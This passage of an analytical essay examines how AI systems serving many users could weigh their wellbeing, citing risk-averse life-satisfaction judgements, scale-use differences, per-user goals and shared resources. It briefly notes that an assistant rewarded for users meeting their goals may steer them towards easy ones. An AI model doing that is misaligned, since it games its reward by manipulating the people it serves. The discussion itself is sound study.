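Cooper and colleagues then asked what level of life satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual British distribution. The plain average was 7.45. Participants' personal choices implied an equivalent level of 6.99 or 6.80, depending on how the researchers combined people's preferences. Their choices for society implied 6.53 or 5.69, up to 1.8 points below the average. These gaps may be too large, because people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. A standard correction for this reduced the gaps to between 0.30 and 0.74 points, and the most extreme correction the researchers tried reduced them to at most 0.36.

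Unequal steps on the scale probably don't fully explain the choices. If the value of each two-point step is spread evenly over its two points, the typical ratios imply a C of about 0.3 for personal choices and 0.5 for social ones, whereas Kaiser and Lepinteur's estimates of how unevenly people space the answers are mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. Cooper and colleagues likewise argue that people can see the steps as equally large and still care more about the lower ones. On this view, giving low answers extra weight is a value judgement that many people share.

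Cooper and colleagues conclude that AI systems making decisions for others, especially for large populations, should be more cautious than a plain average would make them. They also want limits, such as human rights, that a system may not violate for the sake of a higher total. They recommend that any system that needs these utilities operate only under human supervision for now, and perhaps always.

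Their method still has to compare people. To combine participants' curves, they scaled each curve to have the same standard deviation over the British distribution of life satisfaction, which they interpret as equal voting power. This variance normalisation assumes what the comparison was supposed to establish. They also leave open whether to use personal or social choices, and whether a system should respect strong risk aversion as a preference or correct it as a bias.

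Giving more weight to low answers also makes shifters matter, even when the same people live under every policy. With a ratio of 6.1, raising an answer from 4 to 6 counts about six times as much as raising one from 6 to 8. If two users are equally well off but one habitually answers two points lower, the system could give that user's gains six times the weight of the other's. Users would also have a stronger incentive to understate their wellbeing.

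### Serving each user's own goals

A system could avoid adding up wellbeing by helping each user with goals they choose. Ana might ask her assistant to help her finish a course, while Ben asks for help sleeping better. The developer would judge each assistant by its user's progress. No one would need to compare a point on Ana's wellbeing scale with a point on Ben's, or decide whether finishing a course is worth more than sleeping well.

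This is close to what Laukkonen and colleagues mean by user-authored flourishing. They would let people choose between a system that simply follows instructions and one that supports their long-term development. They also want communities to be able to adapt systems, with many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. Such choices respect differences in what people value, but an assistant can still influence users' goals. If it is rewarded whenever users meet their goals, it may steer them towards easy ones.

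When one model serves every user, the developer again has to compare them. Suppose a change in training makes the model more direct, which helps Ana finish her course but discourages Ben. The developer has to choose one version or pay for two. Counting the share of goals that users achieve would give a single score, but it would treat everyone's stakes as equal, as relative utilitarianism does. Separate settings for each user reduce the problem, although someone still has to choose the default for people who never change them.

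Developers also have to compare users' wellbeing when users share limited resources, such as computing power or a human adviser's time. The developer could avoid measuring wellbeing by giving everyone an equal budget to spend on their own goals, but this ignores differences in need. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben shared 100 hours of an adviser's time, and Ben's reported gains were twice as large as Ana's for the same number of hours. Their reports would be the same whether Ben really gains twice as much, in which case giving him 80 hours is best, or only uses more of the scale, in which case an equal split is best. Choosing the wrong one of these two splits loses about 5% of the possible benefit in either case.
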